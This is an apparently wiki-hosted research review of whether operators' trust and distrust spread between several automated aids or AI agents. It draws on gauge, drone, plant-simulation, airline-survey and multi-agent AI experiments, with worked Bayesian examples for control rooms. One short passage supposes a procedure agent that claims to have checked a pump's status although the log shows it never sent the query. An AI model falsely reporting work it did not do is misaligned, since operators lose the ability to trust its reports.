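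Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review this literature in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* and report that the feedback did stop Walliser's participants from trusting every drone equally. However, trust in the reliable drones also fell. Lopez and colleagues call this the "pull down" effect, in which people lose trust in the faulty component and, to a lesser extent, in the others. They still classify it as system-wide trust because they count any contamination between components as system-wide.

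That is a very demanding standard for agent-specific trust. It puts an operator who rates the faulty agent at 40 and lowers a good one from 90 to 88 in the same category as one who rates both at 65, even though the first distinguishes between the agents fairly well and the second does not. If system-wide trust means trusting every agent equally, the drone experiment found something weaker, and so may have some of the gauge experiments, whose conclusions are qualified by words such as "largely".

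### False alarms and misses

An alarm aid affects what an operator does both when it sounds and when it stays silent. In work from 2001 and 2004, the psychologist Joachim Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no action because the aid is silent "reliance". (The rest of this report uses "reliance" for both.) The distinction matters because false alarms give an operator reason to doubt the aid's alarms, while misses give reason to doubt its silence.

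Suppose two aids each monitor a gauge that fails in 50 of 100 checks, and each aid makes 30 errors, so both are 70 per cent reliable. The first aid's errors are all false alarms, so only 50 of its 80 alarms are right (62.5 per cent), but all 20 of its silences are. The second aid's errors are all misses, so all 20 of its alarms are right, but only 50 of its 80 silences are (62.5 per cent). A sensible operator would check the first aid's alarms and ignore the gauge when that aid is silent. With the second aid, she would act on every alarm and keep looking at the gauge between alarms.

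People seem to respond selectively to automated aids in some circumstances. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment in which 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring a signalling system, which was 90 or 60 per cent reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The false-alarm rate affected whether participants acted on signals but not whether they relied on silence. The paper proposes that trust matters only when an operator faces a noticeable choice and takes some risk by depending on the system. An alarm presents such a choice, but silence usually doesn't because there is nothing on the screen to accept or reject.

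The separation broke down with several aids. In Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, participants monitored eight gauges. One aid was 70 per cent reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, and the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error reduced trust in the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more, on both of Meyer's measures. Participants who had seen one aid raise false alarms became less willing to act on the other aids' alarms and less willing to trust their silence, even though a false alarm from one aid is no evidence that another has missed a fault.

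It is not settled why false alarms should do more damage than misses, but one plausible reason is that people notice them more. A false alarm sends participants to a gauge that turns out to be normal, whereas a miss counts against the aid only if they find the fault themselves. Ross (2008), in the University of Central Florida dissertation *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, also found that false alarms did more damage when the same agent made both kinds of error. Participants agreed with an agent's next correct recommendation 80 per cent of the time after a false alarm, compared with 95 per cent after a miss. Ross points out that earlier research had usually found misses more damaging, because people can interpret a false alarm charitably, while a miss they notice is plainly an error.

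The ranking might change in a plant. An operator may need half an hour to find out that an alarm was false, and by then she may have stopped thinking of it as the agent's mistake. A missed leak will eventually come to light and will probably lead to an investigation. For a developer, the safer lesson from the gauges is that an alarm agent tuned to warn too often could reduce the operator's trust in the other agents, including her trust that nothing is wrong when they report nothing.

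### Experiments in which people told agents apart

In the oldest experiments in this field, by contrast, trust in one automated subsystem could change independently of trust in the others, according to a summary by Lopez and colleagues. In these studies, published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. Of the tasks described here, this one most resembles process control.

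In a later study, *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) formed 60 command-and-control teams, each with one human operator and two software agents that recommended actions. The teams had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. After each scenario, the researchers measured the operator's workload and understanding of the situation. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones. Team performance and how often operators corrected bad advice both depended on operators' knowledge of the agents' reliability and on the proportion of tasks on which the agents were unreliable.

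This result is encouraging, but the main measure was acceptance of bad recommendations. An operator can score well on it by learning which recommendations to reject, whichever agent they come from, so the result is weak evidence about whether she trusted one agent more than the other. It does suggest that people can use knowledge about reliability when the failures have a pattern. Fan and colleagues were interested in systematic failures, and concluded that even a minimal basis for understanding when to trust an agent helped.

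Ross's dissertation answers the original question more directly, because she measured both discrimination and spillover. In her main experiment, 329 participants with an average age of 21 watched two video feeds from ground vehicles searching an office building. They had to decide whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had an agent that recommended an answer, which participants could ignore. Each agent was right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time, and participants had to work out for themselves how reliable it was over 60 clips per feed.

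Some participants worked with two weak agents, some with two strong ones, and some with one of each. A control group received no recommendations. Ross also led different participants to believe that the agents were two fellow students, two identical robots, or two robots that looked different, but the same program produced all the recommendations. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in each agent on a nine-point scale.

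| What participants believed | Weak agent, beside another weak one | Weak agent, beside a strong one | Strong agent, beside another strong one | Strong agent, beside a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 5.59 | 6.03 | 7.07 | 6.84 |
| Two people | 5.40 | 6.30 | 6.65 | 7.21 |
| Two different robots | 5.71 | 6.15 | 7.34 | 6.64 |
| Two identical robots | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.21 | 6.63 |

Participants who had one weak and one strong agent trusted the strong one more, by about 0.8 points (0.45 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect). The difference was about 1.5 points between participants who saw only strong agents and those who saw only weak ones. Seeing both kinds side by side therefore nearly halved the difference in trust, although one might have expected a direct comparison to increase it.

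Most of this shrinkage came from the weak agent, which was trusted more when paired with a better one (by 0.24 standard deviations). Trust in the strong agent fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. So besides the "pull down" effect, a better agent can raise trust in a weaker one. The gauge experiments could easily have missed this because their conclusions are based mainly on results for the reliable aids.

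The three lower rows of the table are harder to interpret because each average comes from only about 33 participants. Ross had predicted that people would keep their trust in two human teammates most clearly apart, and their trust in two identical robots least. The trust results were nearly the opposite, with the largest average spillover for the human teammates and the smallest for the identical robots. In the human pair, both agents gained trust from being mixed, though the strong one's gain was not statistically reliable. This pattern is a poor basis for a design rule.

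Participants' agreement with the agents followed a different pattern from their trust ratings. Participants with mixed agents gave the same answer as the strong one 83 per cent of the time and the weak one 77 per cent. Those with two strong agents agreed with them 85 per cent of the time, so pairing a strong agent with a weak one lowered agreement with the strong one. Agreement with the weak agent did not change. Ross found a correlation of only 0.37 between trust and agreement, so it is not surprising that spillover affected the two measures differently.

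A person who ignores both agents will still agree more often with the more reliable one, because she is usually right herself. This is a problem for Ross's interpretation of the six-point gap in agreement as evidence that participants adjusted their reliance to the agents' reliability. In an earlier experiment of Ross's, participants without an aid were correct on about 82 per cent of clips. Suppose a person with that accuracy ignored the agents, there were only two possible answers, and her mistakes were independent of theirs. She would agree with an agent whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 79 per cent of cases for the strong agent and 0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 66 per cent for the weak one. The gap would be 13 points without any reliance, more than twice what Ross observed.

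On these assumptions, the actual agreement rates of 83 and 77 per cent mean that participants followed both agents to some extent, and followed the weak one more often than they should have. Someone who is 82 per cent accurate alone, and cannot tell when an agent is right, does best by always following the 95 per cent agent and never the 75 per cent one. That person would agree with the first agent in 100 per cent of cases and with the second in 66 per cent. The calculation is rough. The 82 per cent comes from people who watched one feed, and those with two feeds probably did worse alone, which would have given them more reason to accept help. People and agents may also have made errors on the same difficult clips. Still, agreement alone is poor evidence that a person relies selectively, and the trust ratings are better evidence that Ross's participants told the agents apart.

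### Do tasks, displays or participants explain the difference?

The evidence seems to rule out the size of the difference in reliability as the reason the studies' results differ. The gauge experiments that found the strongest signs of pooling used aids that were 70 and 100 per cent reliable, a wider gap than Ross's 75 and 95. The number of aids does not explain much either, since Keller and Rice, Ross, and Fan and colleagues all used two.

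Task similarity is a more promising explanation. The gauges in an aviation display all do much the same job, as do four drones that identify targets. The subsystems of the pasteurisation plant did different jobs, and trust in them stayed separate. In a master's thesis, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) tested this idea with three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the automation in a task involving animals became less reliable, participants lost trust only in that automation. Atchley warns that coding errors in another task, which used dials, compromised the findings.

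Operators do not always pool their trust in aids that do similar tasks. Ross's two feeds involved the same task, yet her participants rated the agents differently. Different functions do not guarantee separate trust either. Lopez and colleagues cite a study of transport automation in which trust spread between components despite an attempt to make them easy to distinguish. Task similarity probably makes spillover more likely, so spillover should be less likely in an advisory tool whose alarm agent and procedure agent have distinct jobs. But it is not safe to assume from this that operators will keep their trust in such agents apart.

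Differences in appearance seem to have less effect than one might expect on whether operators trust aids separately. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which participants worked with four drones that were either similar or different in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance suggested system-wide trust in both conditions. Lopez and colleagues think that participants noticed the differences but regarded each drone as just another drone. Similarly, in Ross's study, participants with one weak and one strong robot distinguished least between them when the robots looked different.

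The only participant trait that clearly mattered was experience, in the command-and-control study. Ross gave her participants questionnaires on their tendency to see human qualities in robots or objects, their trust in other people and their attitude to automation. The first of these had almost no overall relation to trust in the agents or agreement with them, and a few stronger correlations appeared only in particular subgroups. Men and women did not differ in trust or agreement. None of these experiments compared licensed operators with novices.

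I suspect that measurement explains as much as any of these.

Ratings and behaviour can differ within one experiment, as they did in Ross's work and in a smart-home study by Lopez and colleagues. When a single voice spoke for every room's automation in that study, participants changed their trust in all of the rooms' systems but reduced their use of only the faulty one. Researchers usually find spillover when they test whether trust in the good aid fell at all, and often find discrimination when they test whether participants still preferred that aid. *Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024), a review that lists 17 unresolved questions, describes many inconsistencies in research on trust, which it treats as including this "contagion" between systems. On this evidence, the most defensible answer is that people do tell aids apart, but less sharply than the aids' records warrant.

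### From gauges to control rooms

Licensed operators may be better or worse than students monitoring a gauge at keeping their trust in separate agents apart. Operators know the plant and can often judge from other signals whether an agent's answer makes sense, which should help them attribute an error to the right agent. The experienced operators in the command study had a similar advantage. But licensed operators also work under more pressure and for much longer than ten minutes, and they may have firm opinions about software from years of using other tools. The experiments cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

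Conversational agents differ from gauge aids even more. A gauge aid answers the same yes-or-no question every time, whereas a procedure agent does several jobs, some better than others, and presents all its answers in the same fluent prose. An operator could keep her trust in two agents completely separate and still pool her trust across one agent's different jobs. An agent's silence is also harder to interpret. A gauge aid is silent when it has found no fault, but a chat agent may be silent because it found nothing, timed out, or never received the question.

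The laboratory aids were also separate by design, so participants were wrong to lose trust in a perfect aid because another aid made errors. That loss of trust could be reasonable in a control room where the agents share a language model or a data feed.

The largest difference may be the amount of evidence. Ross's participants saw 60 recommendations from each agent within ten minutes, in which the strong agent made 3 errors and the weak one 15. An operator might consult a procedure agent only a few times a week. Suppose she has seen five answers from an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and five from one that is right 75 per cent of the time, and has recognised every error. There is a one-in-three chance that the weaker agent has made no more errors than the better one. Even an operator who remembered each agent's record perfectly would often have no grounds yet for telling them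 apart.

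## What decides how far distrust of one agent spreads?

When an alarm agent misreads a plant tag, how far the operator's distrust spreads depends on what she thinks has failed. It could be the agent's reading of that tag, everything the agent does, every agent in the tool, or artificial intelligence in general. Experiments have found that the spread varies widely. In a simulated process plant, distrust did not spread beyond one component. In surveys about imagined flights, a fault in the oxygen masks lowered trust in the crew and the airline's chief executive.

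The most plausible explanation for this range is that people had more separate evidence about the working parts in some studies than in others, but no experiment has tested this directly. The findings come from plant simulations, online surveys and scripted AI systems, not from operators using several language-model agents. It can also be reasonable for distrust to spread if the parts might share a cause of failure, so each result has to be checked for one.

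### Distrust inside a simulated plant

*Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. Participants' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that did not affect the system's overall performance. Participants who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of that component less. Their distrust did not spread to a second, independent component in the same system or to other systems.

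An engineer might also limit distrust to the faulty component. Its functions are likely to share parts or control logic, so a fault in one is evidence about the others but gives no reason to doubt an independent component. Lee and Moray's experiments are consistent with this, since trust in one subsystem of their pasteurisation plant could change without affecting trust in the others. By the same reasoning, an operator whose procedure agent has picked the wrong document should also be warier of that agent's judgement about entry conditions.

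One attempt to replicate a different finding of Muir and Moray's has failed. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) followed the original procedure, with undergraduates and a simulated pasteuriser, to test the claim that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's online catalogue of replications records the outcome as a failure in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. This does not contradict the finding about where distrust stopped, but it is a reason not to lean too heavily on that finding, which comes from the same paper.

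### Imagined failures on aircraft and in cars

Distrust had much wider boundaries in a series of online surveys by Stephen Rice, co-author of the gauge experiments, and his colleagues. In the basic version, respondents imagine a four-hour flight on which an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot explains that the mask automation failed and that there is no emergency. A control group imagines the same flight without the incident. Everyone then rates their trust in the automation that runs the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screens, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

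Winter, Rice and Reid (2014), in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, put this story to 98 Europeans, whose trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, found the same kind of spread among Americans, and then found it again with a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. Its readers had less trust in the car's cruise control, reversing camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

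Distrust also spread between machines and people. Mehta and Rice (2016), in *System Wide Trust*, asked respondents in the United States and India about the five devices and five people: the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The mask failure lowered trust in the people too. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, tested the reverse with 400 respondents in the same two countries. In their scenario, the aircraft descends unexpectedly and the pilot admits that he made an error. Respondents then trusted the automated devices less. Distrust spread furthest in Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015), *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident*, where an accident at one airline lowered trust in every airline.

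The table shows how strongly the failure affected trust ratings in four of these surveys. The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the failure explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

| Survey | What failed | Respondents | Variation explained by the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | Oxygen masks | 98 Europeans | 9% (five devices) |
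| Rice and colleagues, flight | Oxygen masks | 94 Americans | 37% (five devices) |
| Rice and colleagues, car | Low-fuel light | 120 Americans | 33% (five devices) |
| Mehta and Rice | Oxygen masks | 392 Americans and Indians | 18% (four devices and five people, without the masks) |

Unlike the last figure, the first three include the device that failed, so they overstate how far distrust spread. In both American surveys, respondents also lost more trust in some devices on the aircraft or in the car than in others.

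The same airline maintains the masks, the flaps and the landing gear, so a fault in one is some evidence about how well it looks after the rest. Winter, Rice and Reid therefore seem too harsh in considering it to some extent illogical for passengers to link the failed device to the others. Passengers could reasonably trust the maintenance manager less, but trusting the co-pilot less would be harder to justify. When Mehta and Rice left out the masks, they averaged the five people into a single score, so that score cannot show whether respondents made this distinction. A passenger may also doubt the pilot's reassurance that nothing is wrong. In the car story, the driver checks the tank herself and knows that the warning was false, but a neglected warning light could still suggest that the brakes have been poorly maintained.

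Distrust that spreads from the pilot to the landing gear is the hardest to justify, because the pilot's error is no evidence that the gear is faulty. Even then, a passenger who feels the aircraft drop might suspect the autopilot, whatever the pilot says.

How far distrust should spread depends heavily on what a person has already seen of the other agents. In the earlier example of two agents with a shared software layer, one unexplained error by the alarm agent raised the procedure agent's expected error from 12 to 18 per cent. If the operator had already seen the procedure agent give five correct answers in a row, and the state of the shared layer had not changed, the same alarm-agent error should raise the figure only from 10.1 to 10.5 per cent, because a faulty layer would probably have made some of those answers wrong.

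Survey respondents had no such record for the flaps of an imaginary aircraft, so they had more reason to spread their distrust than participants in the gauge experiments, who lost trust in perfect aids that they had watched succeed. An operator who has used the same agents for months is in a similar position to the gauge participants. However, the other agents' past successes are evidence only against faults that already existed. If someone updated the shared model last night, an error this morning may be the first sign of a problem that affects all the agents.

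### Are some people more prone to it?

Rice and colleagues also examined whether distrust spreads further in some people than in others. For everyone who had read a failure story, they calculated how far each trust rating fell below the control group's average. They then tested whether a dozen or so characteristics predicted this loss of trust, including age, gender, income, education, fear of flying, and knowledge of automated devices. The only predictor, in both the flight and the car survey, was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in lost trust in the working devices on the flight, and 18 per cent in the car.

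Negative feelings predicted the loss of trust in the failed device about as well as they predicted the loss of trust in the other devices. On the flight, respondents whose feelings were one standard deviation more negative lost 0.40 standard deviations more trust in the failed masks and 0.45 more in the other devices. The figures for the car were 0.38 and 0.43. The surveys therefore identify people who lose a lot of trust in all the devices after one fails. Identifying people whose distrust spreads further would require comparing respondents who lost the same amount of trust in the failed device.

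Respondents answered the question about their feelings after reading about the failure and rating their trust, so their answers may partly reflect their reaction to the story. Only about 50 people in the first survey and 60 in the second had read a failure story, which is too few to detect a modest influence of age or experience. The surveys therefore can't rule out the other characteristics, although Rice and colleagues call the effect widespread regardless of personal traits.

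Feelings do seem to matter in the larger surveys. Among Mehta and Rice's Indian respondents, the correlation between reading about the failure and trusting the working devices was −0.35. It fell to −0.18 after controlling for how respondents felt about the scenario, so emotion appeared to account for about half of the effect. But the questionnaire measured feelings and trust at the same time, and a passenger who has stopped trusting an aircraft will also feel worse about being on it. The results therefore show at most that distrust and bad feeling spread together.

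If emotion does cause some of the spread, an operator could know that two agents have nothing in common and still distrust both after one raises a false alarm that wastes half a night's work. None of the surveys included trained operators, and Rice and colleagues acknowledge that pilots might respond differently from the public.

### One AI with several jobs

A single language model can do many unrelated tasks, which raises the question of whether distrust formed in one task spreads to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how experience with one task affects what people expect in the next. In the study, 240 American adults recruited online did three tasks in random order, with ten questions each. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day's travel, and answered questions about pictures. The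 same simulated AI was available throughout, and its answers were scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer correctly. For each question, they chose to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own if they had given one, and revised their estimate.

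Participants who finished one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than another participant's began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. So if one participant left the grammar task believing the AI was right 35 per cent of the time, and another left the picture task believing it was right 85 per cent of the time, they would start the travel task about 15 to 22 points apart, although the AI was equally good at travel planning for both. Part of this link could exist because some people give high ratings to everything. However, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left participants' own estimates out of the analysis. Since the order of the tasks was random, this is better evidence that the experience itself carried over.

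Once a task had begun, participants corrected their estimates slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each revision with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require:

revision = (outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n* is how firmly the person held her starting estimate, measured as an equivalent number of earlier answers. The researchers worked out *n* by asking participants in advance what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. For example, a person who starts at 60 with an *n* of 9 should drop by 60/10 = 6 points if the first answer is wrong. Participants typically changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula required, and therefore by about half as much as their own predictions implied. Distrust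 carried over from an earlier task could therefore outlast several correct answers.

With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy also raised a participant's odds of letting it answer by about a fifth. For the two hypothetical participants who begin the travel task 15 to 22 points apart, the more optimistic one's odds of delegating would therefore be roughly a third to a half higher.

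Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This is debatable, since the same AI did all three. Watching an AI fail at grammar gives a person some reason to doubt that it can plan a journey, depending on how closely its abilities are linked across tasks. In this experiment the carry-over misled people, because the AI always did worse after its best performance and better after its worst, and nobody had told participants this. Participants also made some allowance for the task, revising their expectations upwards when they moved to travel or pictures, compared with grammar.

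The result concerns distrust spreading between the jobs of one agent, as it did between the functions of one component in Muir and Moray's plant. It does not show that distrust would spread from one named agent to another. It applies most directly to tools such as the UNICOS prototype, whose agents the operator sees as a single assistant. If that assistant has just explained a fault poorly, she may expect less of it when she asks what a symbol means, even though a different worker agent will answer.

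### From one AI to AI in general

Two other experiments deal with separate systems, and Biswas and colleagues summarise both. In *One Bad Apple* (2024), Richardson, Sachin and Schecter had people use several algorithms for prediction tasks. Poor performance by one algorithm made participants less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This resembles the situation of an operator with several agents, because it concerns people's willingness to use separate pieces of software. If the algorithms had nothing in common, participants were wrong to lose trust in the others.

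*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared reactions to AI and human wrongdoing in simulated tasks with several agents. After seeing one AI behave harmfully, participants extended their distrust and moral concern to all AI systems, more strongly than they did to humans after one human behaved harmfully.

Unlike the other results discussed here, the double-standard finding is about moral judgement. A person could condemn AI systems in general as likely to harm people and still accept an AI's list of alarms as correct. The experiment therefore does not measure how reliance on advice spreads.

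The double standard is partly reasonable. Two AI systems may run on the same model, so harmful behaviour by one can be stronger evidence about the other than one person's behaviour is about another's. This justifies distrusting other systems built on the same model or trained in a similar way. It gives much less reason to distrust every AI system, as participants did.

Operators could still judge an agent morally if it appeared dishonest. If a procedure agent reports that it has checked a pump's status but the log shows that it never sent the query, an operator might regard this as a lie and lose more trust in the other agents than she would after an ordinary mistake. This is a guess, since neither experiment measured reliance on operational advice.

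### When people see the second agent work

Distrust did not spread in an experiment where people watched one adviser fail and another correct the mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 online participants play students choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In half of the versions, the adviser failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, found it by asking an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

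Participants whose version included an AI rated the adviser, the AI, and the two as a team on three statements each. The table shows how the adviser's mistake affected these ratings.

| Who participants rated | Statements on which the mistake lowered trust | Variation explained on those statements |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 3 of 3 | 8–11% |
| Adviser and AI as a team | 2 of 3 | 4–6% |
| The AI assistant | 0 of 3 | – |

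The adviser took most of the blame even though the final advice was always right. When the adviser worked without an AI, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 among participants who saw no mistake and 64 among those who saw one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the figures were 83 and 67. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in by itself made no detectable difference to any of the ratings.

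Participants were right not to blame the AI, which had no part in the mistake and had just caught it. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the AI received no credit for its correction, but a single success is weak evidence of reliability, especially for someone who already expected the AI to work. The smaller loss of trust in the team also makes sense, because the adviser belongs to it.

The experiment could have missed a small amount of spread. Only 109 participants rated the AI, and the study had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between the adviser's mistake and the way the AI was used. The AI was never wrong, so the experiment could not show whether an AI's error would damage trust in the adviser.

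In both the student study and the imagined flight, a person made a mistake and people then rated the automation around him, but trust in the automation fell only on the flight. The passengers knew nothing about how the flaps or the autopilot had performed, while the students saw the AI do its job and could tell who had made the mistake. This fits the idea that distrust spreads less when people have separate evidence about the part that works. However, the stakes also differed, and a frightened passenger may not reason like someone planning a term's courses. The gauge experiments also showed that separate evidence is not always enough.

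When a reviewer agent catches a procedure agent's mistake, the operator sees one agent fail and the other succeed, so she might lower her trust in the procedure agent alone. Her situation resembles the students', but they only had to distinguish a person from a program, while she has to distinguish two programs that may write in the same style and appear in the same window. If both agents also run on the same model, some of her distrust of the procedure agent should extend to the reviewer.

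## How does trust come to favour the less reliable agent?

Spillover usually narrows the gap in trust between a good agent and a poor one, but it does not explain why an operator would trust the poor one more. That is the most harmful mismatch when agents disagree. It may arise because her experience is misleading, either because she has seen too few cases or because one agent's cases were harder than the other's. She may also judge agents by cues such as a confident tone, which may be unrelated to how often they are right.

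The calculations below use invented figures. None of the experiments tested control-room operators, and most gave each participant a single aid or adviser, so they show what raises or lowers trust in one agent, not how people rank several. Two studies let participants compare several advisers, but one used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer.

### Small samples and unlucky starts

Suppose one agent is right in 90 per cent of cases and another in 80 per cent. To tell them apart, an operator needs judged cases, meaning cases in which she later learned whether the agent was right. The usual statistical standard allows a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference between equally good agents, and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. By that standard, the number of judged cases she needs from each agent is

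*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

or about 200. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 express the two parts of the standard, and the middle bracket measures how much each record varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, agents only five points apart would take roughly four times as many cases. An operator who consults each agent four times a week, and always finds out whether it was right, needs almost a year to distinguish the 90 per cent agent from the 80 per cent one.

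She can act on what she has seen before then, since the agent with the better record so far is still more likely to be the more reliable one. But the evidence is weak, because after ten judged cases each, there is a 16 per cent chance that the worse agent has the better record, and a further 21 per cent chance of a tie.

The more agents a tool has, the more likely it is that one of them will start badly. Suppose a tool has six agents, each right in 90 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent. Each agent has about an 8 per cent chance of making two or more errors in its first five cases, so the chance that at least one of the six does so is 1 − 0.9185⁶, or about 40 per cent. About two crews in five would therefore soon have an agent with a record of 60 per cent or worse, even though it is as reliable as the other five, and they would probably remember which one it was.

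### When the better agent gets the harder cases

More experience with the agents makes up for a small sample, but it doesn't correct for one agent handling harder cases than the other. In this example, one agent is better on both easy and hard cases.

| | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Share of its cases that are hard | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | 95% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
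| Weaker agent | 90% | 60% | 20% | 84% |

The better agent has the lower overall score because most of its cases are hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If half of each agent's cases were hard, the better agent would score 85 per cent and the other 75 per cent. More cases with the same unequal mix would only make the operator more certain of the wrong ranking.

An agent can end up with hard cases because it is good. If the operator answers routine questions herself and takes the hard ones to the agent she trusts most, that agent's record fills with hard questions. The same happens when software passes hard requests to the stronger model. To correct for this, the operator has to compare the agents on cases of similar difficulty, and judge the difficulty before she knows the outcome. Otherwise she may call a case hard only because an agent got it wrong.

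### When an operator stops asking

Later experience does not always correct a wrong impression of an agent, because an operator who stops consulting the agent no longer sees whether it would have been right.

Suppose two agents can answer the same kind of question. The operator starts out expecting each to be right 90 per cent of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it give nine right answers out of ten. She tries each agent five times, and from then on always asks the one she rates higher.

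| | Agent that is really 90% reliable | Agent that is really 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Her expectation at the start | 90% | 90% |
| After five cases | 3 right, so 80% | 5 right, so 93% |
| After she puts 20 more questions to her preferred agent | Not asked, so still 80% | 16 right, so 86% |

Her estimate for the weaker agent falls towards its true value as she uses it. On average it never falls below 80 per cent, so she has no reason to go back to the better agent. If she had put the 20 questions to both agents, the better one would typically have answered 18 correctly. Her estimate for it would then have risen to 86 per cent, and her estimate for the weaker agent would have fallen to the same level.

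This exact pair of starts has a chance of about one in 40. With a milder pair, the misjudgement tends to be corrected as the operator asks more questions. If the better agent had made only one early error, her estimate for it would be 87 per cent, and her estimate for the weaker agent would typically drop to that level after about 15 more questions. In general, an operator finds out when she has overrated an agent, because she keeps using it, but she may never find out that she has underrated one.

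When each agent has its own job, an operator who gives up on one does the work herself, and so also loses evidence of how reliable it is. An agent that posts messages unasked still supplies evidence, but only if she reads them. *Trust Calibration*, another page of the Nuclear AI Wiki, argues, without reporting data, that after many generic, low-value messages an operator stops evaluating the agent's output at all, and so misses the message that matters.

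A single visible error may be enough to start the process. In the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues, whether participants would go back to an adviser depended more on the adviser's mistake than on how the AI was used.

### How much trust one success or failure is worth

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changes from one case to the next. They had 75 adults memorise pictures and then pick out the familiar picture from each of 40 pairs. Participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of cases, depending on the group. After learning whether their final choice was correct, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

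| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Under Bayes' rule, this is the correct ratio for a person who expects an aid to be right 75 per cent of the time. For an aid expected to be right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio should be nine to one. Participants' adjustments did not detectably depend on the aid's reliability, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

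By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the aid that was 70 per cent reliable, 74 in the 80 per cent aid and 82 in the 90 per cent aid. With immediate feedback after every case, the groups with more reliable aids trusted them more.

Trust could favour the less reliable of two agents because the same performance earned different amounts of trust depending on the participant's own answers. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when it led the participant to abandon a right answer than when she ignored it. A right recommendation increased trust more when it corrected her answer than when it confirmed it. The larger increase after a correction is understandable because the aid was more useful in that case, but that did not make it more reliable.

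A rough calculation with these averages shows how the ranking could reverse. If an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time advises on questions the operator always gets right on her own, it would gain 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 3.7, or about 0.7 points of trust per case. An agent that is right 85 per cent of the time, but advises on questions she would get wrong and whose advice she follows, would gain 0.85 × 1.9 − 0.15 × 4.2, or about 1.0 points, so her trust in the less reliable agent would grow faster. This assumes that people add up trust this way when they use two agents, which an experiment with one aid cannot confirm.

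### First impressions in people who know the subject

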